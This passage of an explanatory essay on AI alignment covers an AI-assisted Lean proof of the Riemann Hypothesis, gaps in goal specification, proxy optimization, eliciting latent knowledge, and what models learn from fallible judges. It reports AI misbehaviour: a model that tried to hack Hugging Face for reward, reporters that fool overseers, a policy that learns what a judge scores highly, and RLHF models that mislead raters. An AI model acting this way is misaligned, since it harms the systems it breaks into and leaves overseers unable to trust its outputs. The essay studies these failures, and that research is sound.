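On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he and Claude had drafted a written version of more than 250,000 pages. At one page an hour, a mathematician working full time would need about 125 years to read it. One of the independent kernels used to check the Lean proof took 28 minutes, running 80 threads.

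A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their statement, which answers Buzzard's four questions in turn. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Several checkers had accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. According to Maier, a few more checks were still running on 22 November, but none had rejected the proof.

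People argued little about the statement this time, because the hypothesis takes one line in Mathlib, Alpöge did not write it, and experts had already examined the definitions behind it. Yang-Mills theory was harder because the committee had to work out which formal properties define a Yang-Mills theory. The work left to people therefore depends on how short and familiar the statement is, and hardly at all on the length of the proof.

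The new theorem also implies the October result about 7/8, because zeros with real part 1/2 cannot have a real part above 7/8. This gives mathematicians a second reason to believe that result but no new reason to trust the argument in the 199-page paper.

At the same time, mathematicians were working through a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. They could read his argument but were not yet sure it was correct. They were sure of Alpöge's theorem, although nobody could explain its proof from beginning to end. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

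### What understanding would add

For some purposes, knowing that a theorem is true is enough. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them without following any of its proof. To earn the Clay Institute's prize, however, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication and win general acceptance, and at least two years must pass after publication, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

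In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. According to Understanding AI, the proof was too long and too rough for anyone to say whether it contains either.

A long Lean proof is not a problem when people already have an argument they can follow. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in a 129-page paper in 1995. In 2026, Claude turned the proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. Mathematicians gained a formal check and could still learn from Wiles's paper.

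Mathematicians may come to understand the newer proofs too. Alpöge expects that people will greatly simplify his argument, and he plans to write it up. AI systems can also draft explanations. According to Woit, other groups were using AI agents to turn the Yang-Mills code into prose within hours of its release. But such an explanation could differ from the code as much as OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper differed from its code. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating faithfully from Lean into ordinary language is no easier than translating the other way.

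In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were approaching the subject. They wrote, in a statement that Bastounis and colleagues quote, that mathematics aims above all at conceptual insight, and that solving problems is just a tool and a proxy for that aim. The proxy worked well when people had to understand a problem deeply to solve it. When developers reward a system for proofs that pass Lean's check, it is very hard for the system to earn that reward with a false proof. However, a proof that nobody can follow earns the same reward as one that teaches its readers something, so the system has no incentive to make its proofs easier to understand.

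## Stating goals with limited foresight and human concepts

The Fields medallists could say that a reward for passing Lean's check leaves out insight, but Premise 2 of the argument, that people can specify only goals they can conceive, also covers cases where nobody can say what is missing. The premise combines two problems. People may omit something they care about, and the human concepts they use to state goals may match nothing in the system's ontology (the things and properties it uses to represent the world).

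### Contracts with gaps

Lawyers and economists have studied omissions for decades because a contract, like a goal given to an AI, states in advance what someone else should do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare contracts with reward functions. A complete contract would settle what each side owes in every possible situation, but in practice nobody can write one. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 can look complete while omitting exceptions the parties probably take for granted, such as that the farmer needn't deliver if a hurricane wipes out the crop and the buyer needn't pay for rotten peas.

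Most of the reasons for gaps in contracts apply to rewards too. Drafters fail to imagine some situations and decide others are too unlikely to be worth covering. They leave out matters that no court could verify, much as developers leave out qualities they don't know how to measure. Drafters also sometimes leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then. Of these reasons, only the failure to imagine some situations is a limit on what people can conceive.

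Rewarding only the measurable part of a job can do harm. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the example of teachers paid by their students' test scores, who would spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary might work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. Developers can easily reward speed but can hardly reward consideration for other drivers, so they may have to keep the reward for speed weak.

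People still rely on incomplete contracts all the time. Suppose someone is paid for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her way. Her contract doesn't cover vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows others would blame her or charge her for breaking it. Lawyers call this kind of unwritten obligation an implied term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need systems that consult outside norms as the worker does. They don't think developers could write those norms down, because so much depends on the case. The boxes might contain equipment for trauma patients, and the vase might be sacred to the people who need that equipment.

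In 2018 this was a proposal for research. Current chatbots are trained on enough text about vases and blame to state the implied term when asked, so people no longer have to foresee every case. But a system that can state a norm may still break it. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), mentions a model that tried to hack into the AI company Hugging Face to get reward. The model's training text had almost certainly included the norm against breaking into other people's computers.

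### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes mathematically the harm that can result when a goal leaves out things a person cares about. In the paper's model, a person cares about several features of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one feature means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy goal that counts only some of the features, and the robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

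For example, suppose a video site cares about viewing time, a, and its users' well-being, b. The true value is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The two compete for resources, so a + b cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only a.

| Stage | a | b | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 8.9 |
| The robot has put all unused resources into a | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
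| It has begun to take from b | 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
| The proxy is at its maximum | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Best possible division | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |

The robot helps a great deal at first, then does damage while its score keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles at a final state, every feature omitted from its score will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were any higher, the robot could reduce it a little to increase a feature that the score counts.

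Even so, the site ends with a value of 10.0, more than it started with. (If it had started with 30 of each, worth 11.0, it would have ended with less.) The main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. One is that, for any level of value, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The other is that an omitted feature can fall low enough to do serious harm. The example fails this second condition because b stops at zero, and losing all of it lowers the value by only √20, or about 4.5.

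The result is different if the true value is ln a + ln b, which is closer to how people value things they can't live without. King Midas, whose story opens the paper, starved because his wish for gold left out food. The value starts at 6.0 and rises to 7.4 when a reaches 80. It drops below its starting point once b is under about 4, reaches zero when b is 0.01, and falls without limit as b approaches zero.

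The proof starts from any level of value, such as zero. Among the possible states at least that good, one has the highest proxy, here a = 99.99 and b = 0.01. From that state, the robot can still raise a by taking a little more from b. A robot that raises the proxy as far as it can therefore ends up below the chosen level, however low that level is. If the set of states at or above the chosen level is not closed and bounded, the argument fails and the loss is no longer guaranteed.

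The theorem assumes a robot that never stops optimizing and has the power to continue. A weaker system, or one that the developers stop early, might halt near a = 80 and do only good. The model also assumes that everything people value competes for the same resources. If contented users watched more videos, the robot would have a reason to protect their well-being even though the proxy leaves it out. So the theorem shows that an incomplete goal becomes more dangerous the harder a system optimizes for it. That is a reason to expect more trouble from more capable systems, but it doesn't mean that every incomplete goal is dangerous.

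### Leaving things alone and checking often

One remedy in the paper is for the robot to hold the omitted features at their current levels. In the example, b stays at 20 and the robot stops at a = 80, where the value is 13.4. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But the robot would have to avoid affecting many features that nobody has listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

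The person can also check at regular intervals, and then change the proxy or switch the robot off. Checks alone guarantee nothing, because the robot could ruin b for a tiny gain in a before the next one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot wastes nothing, so it cuts an omitted feature only when it needs the resources. The person can then make progress by choosing a proxy made up of the features that would add the most value per extra unit. When a is 80 and b is 20, an extra unit of b adds twice as much value as an extra unit of a, so the person should switch the proxy to b, and then switch the robot off when both reach 50. If the robot also holds omitted features constant, and the proxy can include at least two features at a time, they prove that repeated updates lead to the best possible state.

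OpenAI's practice of adding new cases to its Model Spec is a version of this remedy. The remedy works only if people react faster than the system changes the world and the system doesn't interfere with their corrections. In the model, the person also sees every feature, including the omitted ones. Someone who forgot to mention well-being can notice it falling and add it to the proxy, but someone who has no concept of it, or no way to observe it, cannot. Frequent checks therefore help much more with poor foresight than with missing concepts.

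### Goals in an outdated ontology

A goal can also go wrong when the person stating it has left nothing out. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines a system that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. When the system adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

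De Blanc suggests translating the goal from the old model to the new one. Let U be the utility of each state in the old model, and let φ be a rule that turns each state of the new model into probabilities for states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average of U over the old states, weighted by those probabilities. He chooses φ, and a second rule for translating back, so that each model predicts as accurately as possible what would happen in the other.

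He tested this on a system whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The model is then corrected to five squares. The best of ten computer searches matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The system's goal would still be to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

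De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The test was also easy in an important way, because the system can detect when it has reached the right-hand end, so both models contain an observation that identifies the goal. People can't point to a sensor reading that identifies a fair society. If they did define a goal by a sensor reading, the system could achieve it by tampering with the sensor.

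John Wentworth, the critic of outsourced alignment research, describes a more general version of the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. Most of what people value is latent, meaning they infer it rather than observe it directly. Someone who wants strangers to be happy wants them to actually be happy, not just look happy. But this person's concept of happiness is part of a human model of the world, and that model may be wrong. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a system should do to help.

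When a person states a goal in terms of a mistaken model of the world, an AI system that uses that model will make bad predictions, but one that uses its own better model may have nothing that corresponds to the goal. Few people would mind if a system dropped a goal about ghosts for this reason. They would find it much harder to accept a better model that didn't include free will or a self that lasts through time, since many people's moral views depend on these.

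Wentworth thinks that some human concepts, unlike ghosts, could be useful even to an alien. Trees, for example, follow a pattern that appears in many places, so examining one tree teaches you about others. *Natural Latents* (2025) states this idea mathematically. A latent variable is "natural" over some parts of the world if it accounts for everything those parts reveal about one another and several of them each reveal it. The temperature of the air in a closed room seems to fit. A thermometer in any corner gives the temperature, and once you know it, the details of one corner tell you almost nothing more about another. The paper proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a concept translates between two ontologies.

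If temperature meets the conditions, de Blanc's system could keep its goal even after it drops atoms from its model of the world. But the guarantee holds only in principle. *Natural Latents* notes that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, says this research has large gaps and too few examples worked out precisely. The proof also doesn't show whether happiness or fairness meets the conditions.

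### The diamond in the vault

Even a goal as simple as keeping a diamond safe can be hard to express in an AI system's terms. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show under a given plan. The system considers many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to understand, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera.

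The predictor must represent the trick somehow, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera will show afterwards. So people would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. The developers could add a second part, the reporter, that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder cases.

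Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates the predictor's representation of what is happening into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

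| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief leaves a fake that nobody can detect | No | Yes |

The developers can train only on cases like the first two rows, where both reporters get perfect scores. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the other reporter because it reproduces those mistakes.

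Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the translator. Extra cameras make fraud harder, but a clever enough plan could fool them too. Penalising complicated reporters might help, because the simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's ontology becomes richer, and the model of the person stays the same size, so past some point the simulator is simpler than the translator.

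AI assistants could also help people label harder cases correctly by teaching them more science. Christiano and colleagues doubt that human understanding would always keep up. They compare a system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why, and think it plausible that the second would cost far more to train. In the worst case, people would have the best model of the world but see nothing in it that corresponds to a diamond. They might still find the match by studying how the model produces its predictions. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens giving us the code that simulates our universe, and suspect that once someone found everyday objects in it, the match would be obvious.

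These counterexamples are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the researchers reject a method if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails, and they do not know which reporter ordinary training would produce. But the vault example shows that people can understand a goal and still fail to specify it. Everyone knows what it means for the diamond to be there, yet a reward based on the video specifies only that the diamond should appear to be there.

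### Research on latent knowledge in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear account of why the problem is hard. The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describe one that uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, though the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter might earn that reward by varying its answers for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

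The strongest negative result came in June 2026, when Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even when all the feedback during training is correct. The table above illustrates the problem, since even perfect feedback on the first two rows can't distinguish the two reporters. The result does not rule out a method that works most of the time, or one that uses evidence from inside the network.

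Some evidence suggests that networks hold knowledge that their answers do not show. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models can estimate how likely their own answers are to be correct, and that researchers can find patterns in a network's activations that track whether a statement is true. The paper proposes telling a model during training how good the oversight of each answer is, across a range from poor to good. After training, people would ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. This relies on the model correctly extending the pattern from real evaluators to an ideal one not seen in training. If the method trains on behaviour alone, as it seems to, Friedl and colleagues' theorem means that success isn't guaranteed.

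*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduced a way to test such methods. The researchers trained models to use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, but deny knowing it. An AI auditor then tries to discover the fact. Because the researchers planted the fact, they can check the auditor's answer, whereas they have no answer key for real hidden knowledge. But people can easily understand and name the planted facts, so the test measures whether a method can uncover a fact that a model denies knowing. It doesn't show whether the method could translate something for which people have no concept.

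Looking inside the network has had mixed results so far. *The Story So Far*, a blogger's review of this research, says that attempts to detect lies with one family of methods generally did no better than simpler techniques. ARC now wants to explain why a trained network behaves as it does, and to use those explanations to predict when its behaviour will change. In the vault example, people would want to know whether the camera will show a diamond for the usual reason, that the diamond is there.

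The plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which ARC's executive director thinks very likely. This contradicts the earlier worry that some outputs have no short explanation. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than training the network was. *Returning to ARC* gives the second bet less than even odds, and gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary. That estimate comes from someone with strong reasons to believe in the project, so the problem is far from solved.

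### Preferences that people do not have yet

Sometimes a person has no existing goal to communicate to a system. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form their preferences when asked about them, and that the way they are asked affects the result.

Slovic's main evidence came from bets. In a 1971 study, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered students pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, and the second gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. On average, the bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Many students chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 students, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain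 the effect away with careful experiments and real money, but it persisted.

A system that asked these students to choose would learn that they prefer the safer bet, while one that asked them for prices would learn the opposite. More data would not settle which is right. But the form of the question matters most when the options are nearly equal or unfamiliar, and people prefer being healthy to being ill however they are asked. So constructed preferences limit how precisely people can specify goals, but they don't make all goals arbitrary.

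The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a deeper version of this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Suppose you could become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say they love it, but that you can't understand what it is like until you try. You can't judge the option by imagining it, and afterwards you would have a vampire's preferences. Paul thinks having a child is similar, because it teaches parents something they couldn't have known beforehand and changes what they care about.

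One answer is to rely on evidence from other people, such as surveys of parents. Paul replies that a person who decides this way no longer chooses based on their own view of their future. Many people would accept this, as they do when they take a doctor's advice. But if an AI system offered a way of life that nobody had tried, there would be no survey to consult. People's later approval would also be weak evidence that the system had given them what they wanted, because the experience itself might have caused them to approve.

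### Specifying a goal without describing it

The main reply to premise 2 is that people can specify a goal as long as they can conceive of a description that picks it out, and the system can work out the rest. For example, a patient can ask for whatever will cure an infection without having the concept of an antibiotic. Hewitt and colleagues accept, in their work on new words for machine concepts, that people can refer to something they don't understand.

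One way to describe a goal is "whatever this person's behaviour shows that they want". In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published methods for inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make observed behaviour sensible. If a commuter takes a longer route through a park every day, the system might infer that the scenery is worth an extra five minutes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a system still estimating what people want also has a reason to value their corrections, because each one is evidence.

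People care about much more than their actions can show. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx calls the task of inferring the rest the value generalization problem. He argues that human values have a structure that would let a system infer some of them from others. For instance, if a system had learned that someone wants to be a good parent, it could predict much about what they would want in situations they have never faced.

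A more ambitious description of the goal is "what people would want after ideal reflection". Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a system that pursues what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they would like to be. The system would act where these idealised wishes agree and hold back where they don't. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of approach indirect normativity. He argues that people today are probably wrong about many moral questions, as earlier generations were, and that a far more intelligent system could better work out the answers. He therefore thinks people should not make their present views permanent.

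If this worked, it would overcome both halves of premise 2. On reflection, people would think of things they had forgotten to mention, and better-informed people would presumably have better concepts. It would also answer Paul, because the system could try to work out what someone would want after understanding every option.

But the description may fit more than one goal. People who reflect in a different order, or hear different arguments first, might reach different conclusions, and Slovic's bets suggest that some would. Someone also has to decide which changes count as improvements. Learning a fact surely does, but it is less clear whether becoming a vampire does. Different people's ideal wishes may also conflict. Drawing on the economist Kenneth Arrow's work, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that no formula can combine everyone's wants into a coherent goal without some collective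 judgement about which values to pursue.

The other difficulty is checking the result. Suppose a system predicts that people would, on reflection, want something that now strikes them as horrible. It might be right, as an abolitionist would have been right to tell a slaveholder the same thing, or it might be mistaken, and they haven't done the reflection that would let them tell which. Indirect specification therefore shifts the difficulty from premise 2 to premise 3, which concerns what people can judge.

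### Preferences and mistakes

Learning goals from people's behaviour is also difficult, because people make mistakes. Suppose a system watches someone play chess fairly well, blunder a few times, and lose. The table shows four possible explanations of the person's play.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Fairly well, with some blunders |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly |
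| To lose | Very badly, nearly always picking moves that help to win |
| Nothing | By reflex |

All four predict the same moves, but a system meant to help should act differently in each case. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They model behaviour as p(R), where the reward function R represents what someone wants and the planner p turns those wants into actions. For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

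Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account, as scientists often do, does not help break such ties. A computer could work out the behaviour from any complete account of wants and planning, so the account can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. "Wants nothing and does this by reflex" is already about that short. The sensible account also has to say which moves were mistakes, so it will probably be longer. Reversing both the wants and the planner, which turns a decent player who wants to win into a terrible one who wants to lose, adds almost nothing to the length.

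Asking the player what they want produces more behaviour to interpret, and the answer helps only if the system is built on the assumption that people usually tell the truth about their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people successfully infer each other's wishes every day. They think this is possible because people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that a system needs such assumptions too.

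Researchers have tried to account for human weaknesses when inferring people's goals from their behavior. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman included one known weakness, the pull of immediate pleasure, in their model of how people plan. When a simulated person set out for a vegetarian café but gave in to a doughnut shop on the way, the model could infer that the person preferred the café overall. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the weaknesses from tasks where the goal is already known. For example, a system could study how someone blunders in chess tournaments, where the player surely wants to win, and apply what it learns to cases where the person's goal is in doubt.

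Language models may make the problem easier in practice. People often write about what they meant to do and what they regret, so a model trained on their text has learned most of their shared assumptions about mistakes. It probably wouldn't infer that a struggling chess player wants to lose. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the assumptions still come from people and not from the behaviour itself.

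Some values would not show in your behaviour even if you acted perfectly. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of caring whether people whose lives you will never affect are happy. None of your choices depends on their happiness, so a system could not learn that you care about it even by observing everything you do. You would have to tell it, or it would have to infer this from your other values, as de Font-Reaulx suggests.

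Borrowed assumptions about mistakes also work better for errors that people recognise. Most people would agree that a chess blunder or a doughnut bought in a weak moment was a mistake, so a system can learn to discount it. But if nearly everyone makes the same error and nobody recognises it, people will write about it as good judgement, and a system that learns from their writing has no obvious basis for treating it differently.

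## What a system learns from judges who make mistakes

A system will probably copy an error that nearly everyone makes, but many errors are more scattered. One rater misreads the question, another is distracted and a third has never studied the subject, so they misjudge different answers. What a system learns from their judgments depends on how much their errors overlap and on what else the system learns from. These two factors also largely determine whether premise 4 of the argument, that people shape AI systems by specifying goals and judging outputs, leads to a capability ceiling or an oversight gap.

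### The argument for a ceiling

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), criticise what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences, for example by marking a cake recipe without baking it. They write that relying on such ratings usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the system cannot discover better strategies that the raters fail to appreciate.

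Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and move 37 fits his argument well. If AlphaGo had learned from experts' opinions of its moves instead of from wins, the experts would probably have rated that move poorly, and the program would have learned not to play it.

The argument works when the raters all undervalue the same strategy and the system has no other evidence for that strategy. Often one of these conditions fails. If raters disagree, their errors can cancel out. The system may also have learned things in pretraining that no rater taught it.

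### When errors cancel out

Suppose three judges each get 70 percent of verdicts right, and their errors are independent. All three are right 34.3 percent of the time and exactly two are right 44.1 percent of the time, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time, more often than any single judge. Adding judges raises the majority's accuracy further.

Now suppose that all the judges make the same mistake on 20 percent of the items. Each judge is right on 87.5 percent of the remaining items, independently of the other judges, which keeps each judge's overall accuracy at 70 percent.

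| Number of judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, same mistake on 20 percent of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

The shared mistake is hard to notice with three judges, but with 101 it accounts for almost every remaining error, and accuracy never exceeds 80 percent however many judges are added.

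Chess experiments have shown a learner benefiting from this effect. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained the models only on the text of the games, without giving them a board or the rules. Three models learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively.

Such a model gives each possible next move a probability, and a setting called temperature determines how it uses those probabilities to pick one. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, so it blunders about as often as the players did. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable move, which amounts to taking a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a model can sometimes do better than the best player by picking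 the most probable move, but never by reproducing the players' proportions.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95 percent against them. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, where the vote avoided a blunder.

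The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues link this to a lack of diversity in the data, since a vote helps only if players make different mistakes. Lichess gives newcomers a rating of 1500, so the vote removed amateurs' blunders but did not produce ideas comparable to AlphaZero's.

These models imitated players and had no judges. But RLHF does something similar with judges' verdicts, because the reward model's scores sum up how often judges prefer each answer. If β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour, the ideal result of the training is

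odds of A over B afterwards = odds before × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose 70 percent of judges prefer A to B, which puts A's score 0.85 above B's, and the system starts out giving each equally often. After training with a penalty weight of β = 1, it gives A 70 percent of the time, matching the judges' votes. With β = 0.1, it gives A 99.98 percent of the time. A weak penalty therefore works like a low temperature, and the trained system can be right more often than the judges who trained it.

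The same calculation applies when the majority is wrong. If 70 percent of judges prefer B because they share a misconception, the system gives B 99.98 percent of the time, even though the other 30 percent judged correctly. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. Adding more raters from the same period would not have corrected these explanations.

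Voting is only one way a model can surpass a group of teachers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. Denoising removes scattered errors. Selection matters when each expert is good at something different. Zhang and colleagues had already proved that a model can surpass experts who each know one area and guess in the others, because knowledgeable answers agree more often than guesses do. Generalization extends the experts' skills to new cases. Abreu and colleagues studied all three with simulated experts and found that several kinds of diversity in the data help.

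### Weak teachers and strong students

A system may also surpass a single teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a weak AI model in place of the human judge.

They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, with whatever mistakes it made. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same strong model on correct answers. The result is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

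share recovered = (student − teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 75 percent, and the strong model trained on correct answers 90 percent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the other two. A student that only copied its teacher would also score 60 percent and recover none of the gap.

On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model taught it. It typically recovered nearly 80 percent when the researchers added a training term that encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. Burns and colleagues explain that GPT-4 already has the ability from pretraining, so the teacher's labels only have to show which task to perform.

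The results were much worse on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The students performed far below the same models trained on correct labels, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman systems.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) helps to explain when the student gains. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. For example, if the right answer is the point (0, 0), the teacher's answer is (3, 4), and the student can express only points on the horizontal axis, the closest it can get to the teacher is (3, 0). The teacher's squared error is 25 and the student's is 9. The difference, 16, is the squared distance between their answers.

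The student has copied only the part of the teacher's error that it could express. If it could express every point, it would copy the teacher exactly and gain nothing. This is a reason for caution about human teachers, because a model pretrained on human writing can express human mistakes very well. Burns and colleagues raise the same concern about their own experiment. Their strong models may not have already learned how a small model errs, whereas future systems will probably have learned in detail how people err. They also note that the pretraining text contained good human answers to these tasks, which nobody can supply for work that no human has done.

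*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also warns against training for too long, because the student then starts to fit the teacher's errors. It finds that the teacher must be fairly accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

A more recent experiment used a judge no more capable than the model being trained. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write short fiction, and used a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge compared stories two at a time on one criterion. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added a new criterion, which counted for half of the reward. After training, people preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5 percent of the time.

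This worked because the model could pick out its better stories more reliably than it could write them. A stronger AI judge rated the story the model chose as its best above a typical one, and the advantage grew when the model had more stories to choose from. So where a judge does limit a system, the limit is the best work the judge can tell apart from worse work, which may be much better than anything the judge can produce.

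Motwani and colleagues also tried the more usual method of scoring each story against a fixed list of criteria. The scores rose steadily, but the stories did not consistently improve, because the model had learned what the judge scored highly.

### Answers that only look right

Human judges can have the same effect on a system. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after ordinary RLHF. The training was not designed to make the model deceptive.

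In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was right, and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write and run tests. Both tasks had answer keys, and the raters earned more for correct verdicts.

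The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models. One had learned from ratings of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model that wrote them for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

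| Task and source of the reward | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In the first row, the raters did worse than chance after RLHF.

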